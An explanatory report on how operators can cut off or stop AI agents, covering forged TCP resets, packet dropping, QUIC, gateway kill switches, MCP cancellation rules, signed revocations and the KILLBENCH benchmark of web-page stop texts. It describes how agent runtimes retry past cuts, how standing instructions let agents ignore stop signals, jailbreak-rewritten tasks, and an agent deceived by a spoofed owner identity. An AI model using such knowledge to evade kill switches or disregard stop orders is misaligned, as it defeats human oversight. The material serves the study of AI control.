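At ICSI, 23% of the suspicious addresses matched a known forging device, 39% had or probably had an innocent explanation, and 17% remained unexplained. Berkeley's large "possibly forged" figure is almost entirely due to one pattern in traffic with China, which Weaver and colleagues believed came from a forging device but found hard to fingerprint. None of these figures is an error rate, and the paper does not give an overall one. It would have been hard to calculate because, for most of the traffic, nobody had an independent record of which resets were genuine.

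The innocent causes varied. Address translators sent resets on connections that were still active. Load balancers, which share requests among a website's servers, seemed to cause out-of-date resets from Google and Yahoo. ICSI's own mail server triggered an alert by sending a reset that belonged to an earlier connection.

Hop counts turned out to be an unreliable way to detect forged resets. Each packet has a hop counter that every router reduces by one, so a reset from a device partway along the path may arrive with a different count from the real sender's packets. But in a week of ICSI's traffic, the counter also changed in 28% of the connections that the responding computer ended with a reset. Weaver and colleagues checked 200 randomly chosen connections with changed counters and found only two that looked unusual.

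Simply counting resets is less reliable. Weaver and colleagues mention a study that was retracted because resets attributed to a provider had come from a local address translator. They also criticise Vuze, a video company that relied on BitTorrent, for accusing the provider AT&T based on total resets, without considering their context. AT&T denied the accusation. The FCC cited Vuze's measurements against Comcast, but it also had Comcast's admission.

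Bartas and Weinstein (2008), in *Spoofed Reset Detection Methodology*, suggested using timing to detect forged resets. Sending data and receiving its acknowledgment takes a fairly steady amount of time. A reset that arrives much sooner than a reply could from the other end probably came from somewhere closer. A forger could wait before sending the reset, but would then risk being too late to end the connection. They treated an early reset as a sign of likely forgery, not as proof.

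In the slides for their paper, Weaver and colleagues conclude that showing a suspicious reset was forged requires a fingerprint or a comparison with other alerts. They could identify Sandvine's device because they had many resets from many connections and had time to compare them. An agent runtime that has just lost its connection has to decide what to do next based on one reset, or perhaps only an error message from the operating system.

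The same traffic also showed operators interfering with each other. Weaver and colleagues found four different fingerprints in traffic with China, and two or more of them on 102 of the 298 affected addresses at ICSI. In one case, a device seemed to be reacting partly to another device's forged reset. They suspected that local providers had installed their own equipment, but acknowledged that their fingerprints might be too narrow and might have led them to count one device twice.

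Some operators had better reasons for using resets. A Japanese provider appeared to use them against computers that were sending spam. At the University of Victoria in Canada, what seems to have been a virus scanner ended a mail server's connection to ICSI in the middle of a message. The message was only a notice that a virus-infected email could not be delivered, so the scanner had probably misidentified it. The server tried again every few hours, and the scanner cut it off each time. This continued for days and produced 96 alerts. Mail servers retry because most failures are temporary, and nothing in the resets indicated that this failure was deliberate.

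### Tampering on a global scale

The largest published measurement comes from Cloudflare, whose servers deliver between 17% and 20% of the world's websites. In *Global, Passive Detection of Connection Tampering*, Sundara Raman, Merino and colleagues examined one in every 10,000 connections to those servers over two weeks in January 2023, recording up to the first ten packets that arrived on each.

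They classed 25.7% of the connections as "possibly tampered". This is an upper bound on tampering, because it includes every connection that had a reset in its first ten packets or went silent for three seconds without closing properly. They then identified 19 patterns typical of interference, which they call signatures. Sixteen involve resets and three involve packets that stop arriving. Together, the signatures cover 86.9% of the possibly tampered connections, or about 22% of all connections.

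| When the connection broke off | Share of possibly tampered connections | Share of these matching a signature |
|---|---|---|
| During TCP's opening handshake | 43.2% | 99.5% |
| Just after the handshake, before any data | 16.1% | 98.7% |
| After the first data packet | 5.3% | 97.9% |
| After several data packets | 33.0% | 69.2% |

A match is still not proof, because the handshake patterns can also come from automated scanners, floods of false connection requests, and browsers that try two routes to a website at once and abandon the slower one. Sundara Raman and colleagues therefore left the handshake patterns out of some of their results.

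The supporting evidence is again statistical. Many packets have an identification number, which most computers either leave at zero or raise by one with each packet. In more than 95% of connections that matched no signature, the number never jumped by more than one. For most of the reset signatures, it jumped by more than one in 40% to 100% of connections, which suggests that a different machine had made the reset. The absence of a jump doesn't rule out a forged reset, because some devices copy the number from the sender's packets. One pattern also appeared only in connections from China and South Korea, and it is hard to see why ordinary software would behave differently there.

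Sundara Raman and colleagues also found large changes in the hop counter in fewer than 1% of connections that matched no signature. This does not necessarily contradict Weaver and colleagues' earlier finding that the counter is unreliable, because they examined only connections that ended in a reset, and most connections without a signature presumably did not.

When a device sent resets, Cloudflare's servers often received the packet that had triggered the interference, because an on-path device cannot block it. When a device dropped packets instead, the triggering packet never arrived, so there was no evidence of the cause at the servers. The researchers could not determine who had interfered in either case, because it might have happened anywhere between the customer and the server.

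*ICLab* (2019), a censorship-measurement project, made test connections from inside the networks it studied and compared them with connections to the same sites from a control machine elsewhere. The researchers concluded that a site was down for everyone if both connections met the same error, and that censorship was probable if only the test connection received a reset in reply to its opening message. They describe conflicting packets as "not infallible proof" of injection, because load balancers can also cause them.

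Cloudflare has published figures on abruptly ended connections since September 2024, and says they reflect scanning, attacks and connectivity problems as well as tampering. For connections that break off early, it counts resets and timeouts together. The figures can help corroborate other evidence, such as reports that Russia was blocking traffic on a large scale, but Cloudflare says in a later post that its data "can't reveal attribution".

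### Why TLS does not help, and what QUIC changes

Encryption has spread across the web since the Comcast case, but it has not ended forged resets. TLS does not protect the TCP header, which the receiving computer's TCP software reads first. If the header marks the packet as a reset and the sequence number is acceptable, TCP closes the connection and reports the loss to the software above it. The TLS software never receives the reset, so it cannot check whether the reset is genuine.

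TLS does limit what an operator can use to choose its targets. Sundara Raman and colleagues explain that a device in the network can normally read only the opening message of a TLS connection, the Client Hello, which includes the website's name in plain text. Most devices therefore decide whether to interfere before the encrypted part begins. An operator could use the name to cut an agent off from its model server, but could not normally pick out one payment instruction from the encrypted traffic. Organisations that have installed their own certificates on their computers are an exception, because their firewalls can decrypt the traffic.

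TLS also has a closing message, called close_notify, which each end is supposed to send before it closes its side of the connection. A third party without the connection's keys cannot forge this message, so a receiver that gets it knows the other end meant to finish. If the connection breaks without it, the receiver knows that some data may be missing, but cannot tell whether a crash, a fault or a forged reset broke the connection.

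QUIC, a newer protocol that the current version of HTTP can use in place of TCP, closes this gap for most of a connection's life. Its 2021 standard, RFC 9000, builds TLS encryption into the transport protocol. Either side can end a connection immediately by sending a close message in an encrypted and authenticated packet, with an error code and an optional written reason. The receiver discards any packet that fails the cryptographic check, so even an operator who can see all the traffic cannot forge a close message.

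An on-path party can still disrupt a QUIC connection before the two ends have agreed on secret keys, because QUIC protects its first packets with keys that anyone watching can calculate.

QUIC also handles the case of a machine that has restarted, lost its keys and can no longer authenticate a reset. While the connection is working, a server can send the other end a 16-byte secret token over the encrypted channel. If the server later crashes and receives a packet it cannot decrypt, it replies with a packet that ends in the token. The receiver recognises the token and drops the connection. This "stateless reset" is meant to look like ordinary encrypted traffic to anyone else. The token is as long as an MD5 digest and as hard for a stranger to guess.

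The standard suggests calculating each connection's token from a single long-lived secret key and the connection's identifier. The restarted server can read the identifier from the incoming packet, so only the key has to survive the crash. Each token can be used only once, because anyone watching the traffic can copy it after the server sends it.

With both mechanisms, the receiver can tell that the stop came from someone who holds the right secret. As with the TCP options for routers, both ends know the secrets, so neither could prove to an investigator which of them had ended the connection. QUIC also does not provide for an authorised outsider. The standard lets several servers share the long-lived key, so a company could in principle give it to a gateway, which could then reset the company's own connections. The standard does not describe this use, which is inferred from how the token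 works.

### Dropping packets instead

An in-path operator can drop QUIC packets as easily as TCP packets, without forging anything. QUIC's cryptography does not prevent this because it protects only the packets that arrive. Programs that can use either protocol often fall back to TCP when QUIC fails, where the operator can use forged resets again.

An operator that drops packets blocks the connection at once and, unlike an on-path device, can hold back a payment instruction that has not yet passed. But dropping is slower than a reset for the two ends, which receive no notice and may wait some time before they give up. A QUIC connection with an idle limit closes without any message when the limit runs out.

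A program whose packets are silently dropped has even less evidence to examine than one that receives a forged reset, which at least has a header and an arrival time. Ensafi, Knockel and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting Intentional Packet Drops on the Internet via TCP/IP Side Channels*, could detect deliberate dropping between two distant machines and work out its direction, but only by statistically analyzing the numbers on one machine's other packets over time. They tested connections to the directory servers of Tor, an anonymity network. Of the connections they found blocked, 98% came from China, and only 0.63% of the Chinese connections they measured got through. These results matched what people already knew about Chinese censorship, which they took as evidence that the method worked. A program whose connection has gone quiet has no such prior knowledge to compare with, and it may be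 unable to distinguish a deliberate block from a crashed server or a damaged cable.

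## November 2024 to November 2026: how an operator can cut an agent's connections

An operator can cut an AI agent's connections by resetting the open ones, dropping the agent's packets, or having a gateway refuse its requests. Internet providers have used the first two methods for years. The third works only if the agent's requests pass through the gateway and the gateway can read them. Several companies now sell such a gateway with a kill switch.

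The methods differ most in what the agent runtime observes and in whether it can simply try again.

| Method | What the runtime observes | What happens to a new attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Reset open connections | An immediate error: the connection broke | It succeeds, unless the operator resets the new connection too |
| Drop packets | Silence, until a timer runs out | It fails if the block also covers the new connection |
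| Refuse requests at a gateway | An error message, possibly with a reason | The gateway refuses it again while the rule is in force |

### Reset, drop or refuse

If the operator resets the payment agent's connection to its model, the runtime gets an error from its operating system almost at once and, like Codex, can reconnect and send its history again. To keep the agent disconnected from its model, the operator has to reset every new connection, as the Chinese filtering system did.

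How long a drop keeps the agent out depends on the operator's rule. A rule that lists both addresses and both ports covers one connection, and the runtime's next attempt will probably use another port and get through. A rule that lists only the two addresses covers every connection between them, including those of anyone else who shares an address. If an office's computers share one public address, a block outside the office could cut the whole staff off from the model server.

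The runtime gets no notice of a drop, so it needs a timer to detect one. For tool calls, the Model Context Protocol recommends a time limit on every request, and a maximum that applies even when the server keeps reporting progress.

A gateway that refuses a request sends a reply. MintMCP, for example, sells a gateway between agents and their MCP tools, with one switch that disables all of an organisation's traffic through it. According to MintMCP, an agent that then calls a tool receives the error "Gateway calls are currently disabled for this organization." Agents that use ordinary web requests get the same message with 403, the web's standard code for a refusal. Existing sessions fail on their next request, which suggests that a call the gateway has already passed on may still finish.

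A refusal doesn't depend on any particular connection. The gateway checks each request, so the runtime gains nothing by reconnecting.

A gateway can also block traffic more selectively than a device that only carries it encrypted. Since July 2026, MCP has required every request sent over the web to include its type in a header and, for a tool call, the tool's name. A gateway can read these without parsing the rest of the request, and Model Context Protocol lists authorisation at gateways as one use for them. The firm in the example could refuse calls to the payment tool while still letting the agent read invoices. A tool's makers can also choose details of a call, such as a region, to be copied into headers. Model Context Protocol requires the server to reject a request if the headers and body disagree, because otherwise a gateway could approve one action and the server could carry out another.

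But a gateway can block only the traffic that passes through it. If the office computer can also reach the payment service directly, the operator may have to drop packets that bypass the gateway.

### Narrow and broad cuts

The November 2026 analysis by Feldgoise and colleagues describes intervention levels that range from chips and other physical infrastructure up to the software and communications through which an AI system acts. Each level has one or more switch owners, who have technical control of the switch but may not be the technology's developer or owner.

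At the network level, a narrow intervention could temporarily block one address, while a broad one could cut the connections between many. Resets and dropped packets are network-level interventions, while a gateway refuses requests that software makes. Feldgoise and colleagues acknowledge that their levels do not correspond neatly to the layers of an AI system.

The right level depends on the incident. To stop a malicious customer of a commercial model, they suggest filtering the customer's address, restricting access to the model's programming interface, blocking the runtime or disconnecting chips. An agent that has escaped its test environment without its operator noticing is harder to stop and may require several broader switches, whose owners have to coordinate. Broader action does more collateral damage, so they want whoever orders a shutdown to look for the least disruptive mechanism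 that will work. That requires knowing where the incident is coming from.

Applied to the payment agent, the choice might look like this (the examples are illustrative and do not come from their analysis):

| Action | Who else it affects | Does it survive a new connection? |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the payment connection | Nobody | No |
| Refuse this agent's requests at the gateway | Nobody, if no other agent shares its identity | Yes |
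| Refuse all calls to the payment tool at the gateway | Every agent that pays bills through the gateway | Yes |
| Drop all packets between the office and the model server | Everyone in the office who uses that server | Yes |

An operator who cuts an agent's connections on the network has to choose between a narrow cut that the runtime can undo by reconnecting and a broad one that affects other people. A gateway can avoid this choice if it can reliably identify the agent behind each request. MuleSoft's product depends on such identification.

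### MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch

MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns, sells Agent Kill Switch as part of its Omni Gateway. Agents on this system reach their models through "model proxies", which can forward or refuse their requests.

In its announcement, MuleSoft claims that an operator can stop a single request, a session, one agent or an entire tenant (a customer's whole account). It contrasts this with platforms where the only option is to shut down the runtime, along with every healthy agent on it. Once an operator stops an agent, no model proxy will carry its traffic and no neighbouring agent will accept its requests. According to MuleSoft, this leaves automated retries and alternative routes "completely inert", and the operator can later restore the agent to exactly its previous state with a single command.

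MuleSoft's instructions to customers, *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, describe a narrower method. The customer gives each agent its own identity in the system that issues credentials. The agent then presents a token containing its identifier and the identity of the person it is working for. The gateway validates the token and compares the identifier, character by character, with those of the agents it has to block.

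A separate detection policy looks for leaks of personal data, attempts to gain extra privileges, and prompt injection, which is text that tricks a model into following someone else's instructions. Customers can add their own rules. The policy only flags an agent, and a person reviews the evidence and decides whether to quarantine the agent. The time between a suspicious request and the block therefore depends mostly on how soon someone does the review. If the customer sets no rules, the policy forwards every request and detects nothing.

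The feature works only on gateways that customers run themselves. An administrator has to apply the kill switch to each model proxy separately, so the announcement's claim that a quarantine covers every proxy is true only if the customer has applied the switch to all of them. The instructions explain how to quarantine an agent, but not how to stop a single request, session or tenant, or how neighbouring agents would come to refuse the quarantined agent.

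They also describe the restore command as giving the agent back its access to the model, which does not return the agent to an earlier state. If the bookkeeper paid an invoice by hand during the quarantine, the restored agent's history would still show it as unpaid.

As the instructions describe it, the quarantine also leaves the agent's tools connected. If the model has already returned a call to make a payment, the runtime can still send that call to the payment service, though it can't get any new calls without the model.

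MuleSoft promises a tamper-evident record of each intervention, including who made it and when, so the customer could identify who ordered a stop more reliably than with TCP. The instructions do not specify what error the agent's runtime receives, so it is unclear whether the runtime could distinguish a quarantine from, say, an expired credential.

The boldest claim appears in Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, which quotes the company: "The kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it." The article also reports that researchers don't yet know whether humans can stop a system designed to evade them. MuleSoft's announcement gives no test results, although it sensibly advises customers to practise stopping and restoring an agent that isn't in live use. Such a drill would reveal a proxy the administrator had forgotten, but it wouldn't show much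 about an agent trying to get around the block.

### CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch

CrowdStrike is a security company whose Falcon software runs on its customers' computers. In September 2026, Shipley, an executive there, told SiliconANGLE that the company did not have a kill switch for rogue agents, at least not in the form customers might expect. CrowdStrike launched one on 3 November.

EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports that customers could block an agent's access to its models at launch, through either CrowdStrike's own AI gateway or another company's. This does not shut down the model provider. CrowdStrike also planned to add a way to terminate agents on the computers where they run, but gave no date, and it was developing controls for cloud systems, identities, online applications and browsers.

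CrowdStrike's own descriptions vary, but its product page, *AI Detection and Response*, is close to the EconoTimes account. It describes cutting off access to "designated AI models and providers" at a gateway, with enforcement by type of agent "coming soon". If customers cannot yet select by type of agent, blocking a model may also stop healthy agents that reach it through the same gateway. EconoTimes describes the block as applying to an agent, so the scope may depend on how the customer has set up the gateway.

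In its overview of autumn releases, CrowdStrike (2026) claims much more, stating in the present tense that the switch terminates malicious agents in real time and prevents them from running again anywhere in the organisation. It adds in a notice at the end that the overview may include unreleased features. The press release, as quoted in Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026), also promises termination, but says that the switch "will give" customers this control.

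Termination would end the payment agent's runtime and all its connections at once, and a ban on restarting would prevent retries. The service's connection to the bank would stay open. The gateway block, by contrast, leaves the runtime working but cuts it off from the model.

Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research firm Gartner quoted on Slashdot, calls a kill switch an emergency brake, "not a rewind button", since it may not reverse messages already sent or transactions already begun. She says its effectiveness also depends on how quickly someone detects the problem, which environments it covers and whether the agent or the security system has been compromised. According to the article, analysts also warn that only extensive use in live systems will show how well the product works.

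### One tool call under two sets of rules

MuleSoft's and CrowdStrike's gateways act mainly on the connection between an agent and its model. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), first released in November 2024, partly determines what happens on the agent's connection to its tools. Its versions of 25 November 2025 and 28 July 2026 contain opposite instructions for how a tool's server should treat a broken connection.

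Under the Model Context Protocol's November 2025 rules (*Transports*), the server (the tool being called) should not interpret a disconnection as cancellation, because one can happen at any time, for example due to network conditions. To cancel, the client (the runtime) should send an explicit notice. The server can also number the messages on its reply stream. If the stream breaks, the client can reconnect, give the number of the last message it received and ask for the rest.

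The final July 2026 rules reverse this, so a closed reply stream now cancels the request. Over the web, Model Context Protocol no longer expects the client to send a separate notice. A later draft of the protocol's rules for carrying messages keeps this arrangement. The July version also removed the means of resuming a stream. According to the protocol's list of changes, a broken stream loses the request, and the client must resend it as a new request with a new number. This requirement presumably applies only to a client that still wants the result, not to one that closed the stream to cancel the request.

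Suppose the agent asks the payment service to pay an invoice, and the payment takes five seconds. The connection breaks after two seconds, and the network recovers one second later.

| Time | November 2025 rules | July 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The runtime sends the request | The runtime sends the request |
| 2 s | The connection breaks; the service keeps working | The connection breaks; the service cancels the request |
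| 3 s | The runtime reconnects and asks for the messages it missed | The runtime sends the request again with a new number |
| 5 s | The service makes the payment and confirms it | The service is working on the second request |
| 8 s | | The service makes the payment and confirms it |

The payment goes through in both cases. The first column describes a service that offers resumable streams, which were optional. Without them, the service might pay the invoice but be unable to return the confirmation on the lost stream.

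The second column applies only if the service stopped in time. If it had already instructed the bank, the repeated request could pay the invoice twice. The July rules forbid the service from sending anything more about a cancelled request, so the runtime cannot use the first request to check whether the payment went through. Because the second request has a new number, the service needs another way to match it to the first, such as the invoice number.

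Now suppose an operator had cut the connection to stop the agent. Under the November 2025 rules, the cut alone should not have stopped the payment. It could even have hindered cancellation, because the runtime needed a working connection to send the cancellation notice. Under the July 2026 rules, the server treats the cut as a cancellation and should stop the first request if the cut comes early enough. But the runtime treats the cut as a fault to repair, and it has to send another request for the payment to be made.

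An operator with a gateway between the runtime and the payment service could act on both sides. The gateway could close its stream to the payment service, which would have to treat the request as cancelled. It could then answer the runtime's next attempt with a refusal. The July rules appear to allow this, but they do not describe it as a way to stop an agent.

Under the older rules, ending a session didn't permanently disconnect an agent either. A server could end a session at any time and then had to answer any further requests in it with a 404 ("not found") error. But a client that received this error had to start a new session, so operators would have needed another way to keep the agent out.

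The designers changed the rules to make servers easier to scale and more reliable. *Make MCP Stateless* (Hefner and Roth, 2025) explains that under the old rules, a server had to remember each client between requests. A large service runs many copies of its server and spreads requests among them, so a client's next request could reach a copy with no record of it. If the copy holding the record failed, the record was lost. To let clients resume a broken stream, the server also had to keep the state of each request after the connection failed. The designers therefore let a dropped connection cancel the request, and require work that has to survive a disconnection to use MCP's tasks.

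Alexander (2026) observes in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* that sessions also had no consistent meaning across clients, even after more than a year in the standard. An operator could not have relied on ending a session to have the same effect in every client.

### What a server can infer from a closed stream

Under the July 2026 rules, a server can tell from a closed reply stream which request to cancel, but not whether anyone decided to stop the agent. A forged reset would close the stream, but so could a user pressing a cancel button, a crash in the runtime, or the runtime's timer, since the rules recommend closing the stream when a request takes too long. An intermediary could also close a connection that seems idle, so Model Context Protocol encourages servers to send an empty comment now and then on long-lived streams to keep the connection open.

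The server can sometimes tell from TLS's closing message that the machine at the other end closed the connection deliberately, but not whether the user pressed cancel or the runtime's timer ran out. If a gateway decrypts the traffic along the way, the machine at the other end is the gateway, so the server cannot tell from the message what the runtime did. MCP's cancellation rules do not include checking for a closing message.

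Tools that run on the same computer as the runtime have no separate stream for each request, so the client must cancel a request by sending a notice that identifies it. The notice can include a reason, such as that the user asked for the cancellation. Over the web, the client closes the request's stream without giving a reason, much as TCP has no standard way for a reset to carry one.

A closed stream also does not show that the agent has stopped. The runtime may have other requests open, to this server or others, and closing one stream does not cancel them. If the same request arrives again a second later, the protocol does not indicate whether the runtime is recovering from a fault or continuing after someone tried to stop it.

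The rule can still work because the server doesn't have to identify the cause. If it stops when nobody wanted it to, the client can resend the request, which takes some time and repeats some work. If it continues after the user has cancelled, it may make an unwanted payment. For a payment service, stopping by mistake is usually less harmful than continuing by mistake, provided the service can recognise a repeated request.

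### Why software treats a bare cut as a fault

The same uncertainty applies to the runtime, but for its purposes a mistaken retry is usually less harmful than a mistaken stop. Connections often break because of crashes, idle timers and weak wireless signals, and the user usually still wants the work done. An agent that gave up at the first broken connection would often fail at long jobs.

A proposal for the November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) let servers close connections at any time, so that they didn't have to hold them open for long periods. Under the proposal, clients were to treat even a deliberate disconnection "the same as a network failure" and try to reconnect. To prevent too many attempts, the server could specify how long the client should wait first.

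Users expect automatic recovery too. In *HTTP MCP server becomes unresponsive after repeated SSE stream disconnects*, a user of Cursor, an AI code editor, reported as a bug that the editor did not recover properly after losing its connection to a tool. The only error shown each time was that the stream had "terminated", and the user guessed that the remote server was closing it. The user had to switch the tool off and on by hand several times per session, and wanted the editor to recover by itself or, after repeated failures, replace the broken client with a new one. If an operator had cut the connection deliberately, such a fix would help undo the cut.

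A developer could make the runtime stop after any broken connection, but then a faulty router or anyone able to forge a reset could stop the agent. The developer could also limit the number of retries. A long enough outage would then stop the agent, but the operator would have to keep it disconnected until the retries ran out.

An explicit refusal lets the developer handle a block differently from a broken connection. The runtime can wait and retry when a connection breaks, but stop and notify a person when it receives a 403 or a message that the organisation has disabled its gateway. If the developer hasn't written a rule for refusals, the runtime may keep retrying after those too, but the gateway will keep refusing its requests until the operator removes the block.

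## October 2025 to September 2026: whether an agent can tell who stopped it

An AI agent's model, its runtime or the services it calls might check who stopped the agent. The model can only read text. The runtime is ordinary software, so it can verify certificates and signatures, and it can identify which connection or person each message came from. A service such as the payment service in the earlier example can also verify signatures, and it carries out the actions that an operator usually wants to prevent.

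| Stop signal | What the model learns | What the runtime learns | What the service learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP reset | At most, that a connection failed | That the connection broke | That the connection broke |
| Refusal over an encrypted connection | The wording of the error | Which server refused | Which of its own rules applied, if it was the one refusing |
| Signed revocation notice | Nothing directly | Usually nothing until a service refuses a request | Which organisation's system sent the notice |
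| Text in the agent's input | What the text says | Which page, tool or person supplied it | Nothing |

### Resets and refusals

A reset gives none of them evidence of its origin, because the receiver checks only that the reset's numbers fit the connection. The model is in the worst position to tell, because it runs only when the runtime sends it a history to continue and so cannot detect a broken connection by itself. If the runtime reconnects and sends the same history again, as Codex can, the model's input contains no trace of the interruption. If a tool call fails, the runtime may add a line to the history recording that the connection broke, and that line is the model's only evidence of what happened.

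The runtime can learn more from a refusal sent over an encrypted connection. When it connects to a server over TLS, the server presents a certificate in which an organisation the runtime trusts confirms that a public key belongs to that server's name. The server then proves that it holds the matching private key, and the two ends agree on secret keys for the rest of the connection. If a 403 error arrives over that connection, the runtime can be confident that it came from the server or gateway it connected to and that nobody along the path forged it.

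The certificate doesn't identify the person who ordered the refusal. The same error could result from a decision by the firm's security team, an automatic rule, an administrator's typo or an intruder who has taken over the gateway. An explanation in the error message helps only if the runtime's developer trusts whoever configured the gateway.

The runtime also can't prove to anyone else that the server refused. Once a TLS connection is open, both ends hold the same secret keys, so either could have produced the message. An investigator would need the server's records, just as they would when routers authenticate with a shared password.

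### Signed revocation notices

A digital signature avoids that problem because only the signer holds the private key needed to make it, and anyone with the public key can check it. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops online identity standards, South (2025) describes two ways for an organisation to tell services that it has withdrawn an agent's access.

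The Foundation's Shared Signals Framework is a protocol for passing news of security events between organisations, and can spread revocations in near real time. Each event travels as a short structured message that the sender can sign. In the payment example, it might work like this:

1. The firm's identity provider, the system that issues its credentials, gives the agent a token for the payment service.
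2. The bookkeeper notices strange payments, and an administrator withdraws the agent's access at the identity provider.
3. The identity provider signs a notice of the withdrawal and sends it to the payment service.
4. The payment service checks the signature with the provider's public key. It also checks that the notice is addressed to it and is not a copy of an old one.
5. The payment service refuses the agent's next instruction.

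Someone who can read every packet on the network cannot forge the notice without the private key. The payment service can verify that the firm's identity provider sent the notice, and can keep it as evidence. Only the identity provider's records could show which administrator was responsible, or whether somebody had tricked that administrator into acting.

Under the framework, the service decides how to respond to an event. With OpenID Provider Commands, a protocol that South calls "emerging", the identity provider instead sends the service a verifiable command, such as "Unauthorize", to end a particular account's session.

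The payment service can stop the agent without also locking out the bookkeeper only if it can tell them apart. Agents often act under their user's identity, so the service's logs cannot show which of the two took an action. South recommends tokens that name both the user who delegated the authority and the agent that received it.

Signing a notice prevents forgery, but an in-path attacker can still block the notice, and the payment service will then keep accepting the agent's instructions. Revocation is also hard when agents pass work to other agents, because some tokens let an agent make a more restricted copy for a helper without contacting the issuer. If the user later withdraws the first agent's access, there is no clear way to cancel the copies at once, a problem South considers largely unsolved. One precaution is to limit the number of operations a credential allows, so that an agent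 with a token for 20 payments can make at most 20 even if the notice never arrives. An expiry time gives less protection, because a fast agent can do a lot in a few minutes.

The notice goes to the service, so the agent normally finds out when the service refuses a request. The runtime can then identify which service refused, and the model receives an error message.

### Text that tells the model to stop

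Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) write in *Ring-0 by Default* that AI agents lack the separation that operating systems keep between trusted and untrusted programs. An agent's standing instructions go to the same model as users' requests, tool results and files, and the model "cannot tell them apart".

That is too strong as a description of how models behave. Runtimes label messages as coming from a developer, a user or a tool, and models learn in training to give these messages different weight. But the labels are part of the same input as everything else. Training makes a model likely to respect them, which is a much weaker guarantee than a signature check.

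OpenAI's Model Spec, the public rules for how its models should behave, has addressed the problem since its first version in 2024. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes a rule that models must by default treat instructions in tool outputs, attached files and quoted text as information, not as orders. In the February 2025 version, according to his *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, untrusted text ranked below the platform, the developer, the user and OpenAI's own guidelines. Under rules like these, a sentence on a web page telling an agent to stop has no authority, but the model can still use it as evidence, for example that the site's owner objects to what the agent is doing.

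Agents do not always check even a claimed identity. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) recounts a case documented by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner. On his instructions, the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. It had identified him mainly by his display name and tone. Messaging systems generally also give each account a fixed identifier, so the runtime could perhaps have checked his identity better than the model did.

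### KILLBENCH

The most detailed test of stop texts is KILLBENCH, a benchmark that Lee, Kim and Park presented in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) and revised in 2026. They consider a website operator who wants to halt somebody else's harmful agent but has no access to its model or runtime. The operator can only put text on the site and hope the agent reads it and stops.

Text meant to stop an agent can fail because the agent never reads it, or because the agent reads it and carries on. Lee and colleagues put the text in the second web page of every run, so they tested only how agents respond once they have read it. Their results are therefore upper limits on how well the text would work in practice.

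The benchmark has 550 malicious tasks on seven test websites. Of these, 250 come from SafeArena, an earlier benchmark, and cover bias, cybercrime, illegal activity, harassment and misinformation. Agents refused many of SafeArena's original requests before reaching a stop text, so Lee and colleagues rewrote 25 requests, each in ten ways, using known methods for getting around refusals. The other 300 tasks cover collecting personal data, writing divisive content and scanning websites for security flaws. They come from ten requests in each category, rewritten in the same ten ways. SafeArena's 250 harmless tasks served as a comparison.

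The tests used four agent configurations:

- a default agent that reads web pages as text
- a multimodal agent that also uses images of the pages
- a "system-prompt-bypass" agent, whose standing instructions tell it in advance to ignore stop signals on web pages
- an uncensored agent, built on a public model that someone had altered to remove its refusals.

Three of the agents each ran on four models: Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6. The uncensored agent ran only on a version of Qwen3.5, making 13 combinations of agent and model. Each combination was tested with four stop texts. The first three were a handwritten command, a legal notice about computer misuse, and a string of characters that a program had optimised against a different model. The fourth, AutoGuard, was produced by automated trial and error to lead a model to conclude for itself that its task was illegitimate.

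Each malicious run had one of four outcomes. The agent could refuse before reading the stop text, stop as soon as it read it, stop after doing part of the harmful task, or never stop. Lee and colleagues' main measure leaves out the early refusals, since the text had no part in them. If *I* is the share of runs in which the agent refused before reading the text, and *K* the share in which it stopped on first reading it, then

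halt rate = *K* ÷ (1 − *I*)

The halt rate excludes early refusals. If 20 of 100 runs end in an early refusal and 40 end when the agent reads the text, the halt rate is 40 ÷ 80, or 50%. A run that stops partway through the harmful task counts as a failure.

| Model | Runs that never stopped when there was no stop text | Average halt rate with a stop text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.8% | 46.2% |
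| Grok-4.3 | 92.7% | about 43% |
| Qwen3.6 | 60.5% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3.5, uncensored | – | 19.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 99.5% | 8.9% |

The figure for Grok-4.3 is calculated from the study's other averages, assuming each combination counts equally. All the averages include the optimised string, which hardly worked on any model. AutoGuard had a mean halt rate of 47.1%, the handwritten command 46.3%, the legal notice 22.6% and the string 3.7%.

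The best individual results were far higher. The command halted the default GPT-5.2 agent in 96.6% of the runs that reached it, and AutoGuard halted the multimodal Grok-4.3 agent in 98.1%. The agent's configuration made a large difference:

| Configuration | Handwritten command | AutoGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal | 70.7% | 70.0% |
| Default | 62.9% | 56.8% |
| Uncensored | 36.4% | 39.5% |
| System-prompt-bypass | 7.7% | 16.4% |

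Agents whose standing instructions warned them about stop signals usually ignored the signals. This is discouraging for a site operator, because whoever builds a harmful agent can also write its standing instructions. Removing a model's refusals had less effect than the warnings did, so the tendency to follow text on a web page seems to be partly separate from the training to refuse harmful requests. The exception was the legal notice, which halted the default GPT-5.2 agent in 73.5% of cases but the uncensored agent in only 0.2%.

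Lee and colleagues then placed the same texts in front of agents doing SafeArena's harmless tasks. They ran this test only on GPT-5.2:

| Stop text | Malicious runs halted on reading it | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% |
| Handwritten command | 52.9% | 0.8% |
| AutoGuard | 50.0% | 22.0% |
| Legal notice | 31.9% | 1.6% |
| Optimised string | 6.1% | 48.4% |

The percentages for malicious runs are averages over GPT-5.2's three configurations and include early refusals in the total, so they are not directly comparable with the halt rates above. Every text lowered the harmless agents' completion rate. Even AutoGuard, the most selective of the effective texts, eliminated almost three-quarters of their successes. The optimised string halted very few malicious agents but still reduced harmless agents' completion by 30 percentage points, so part of the reduction may come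 from confusing the model rather than persuading it to stop.

Lee and colleagues tested each combination only once, and tested only agents that use websites. They did not measure whether a harmful task would have succeeded, so an agent that never stopped may still have failed to do any damage.
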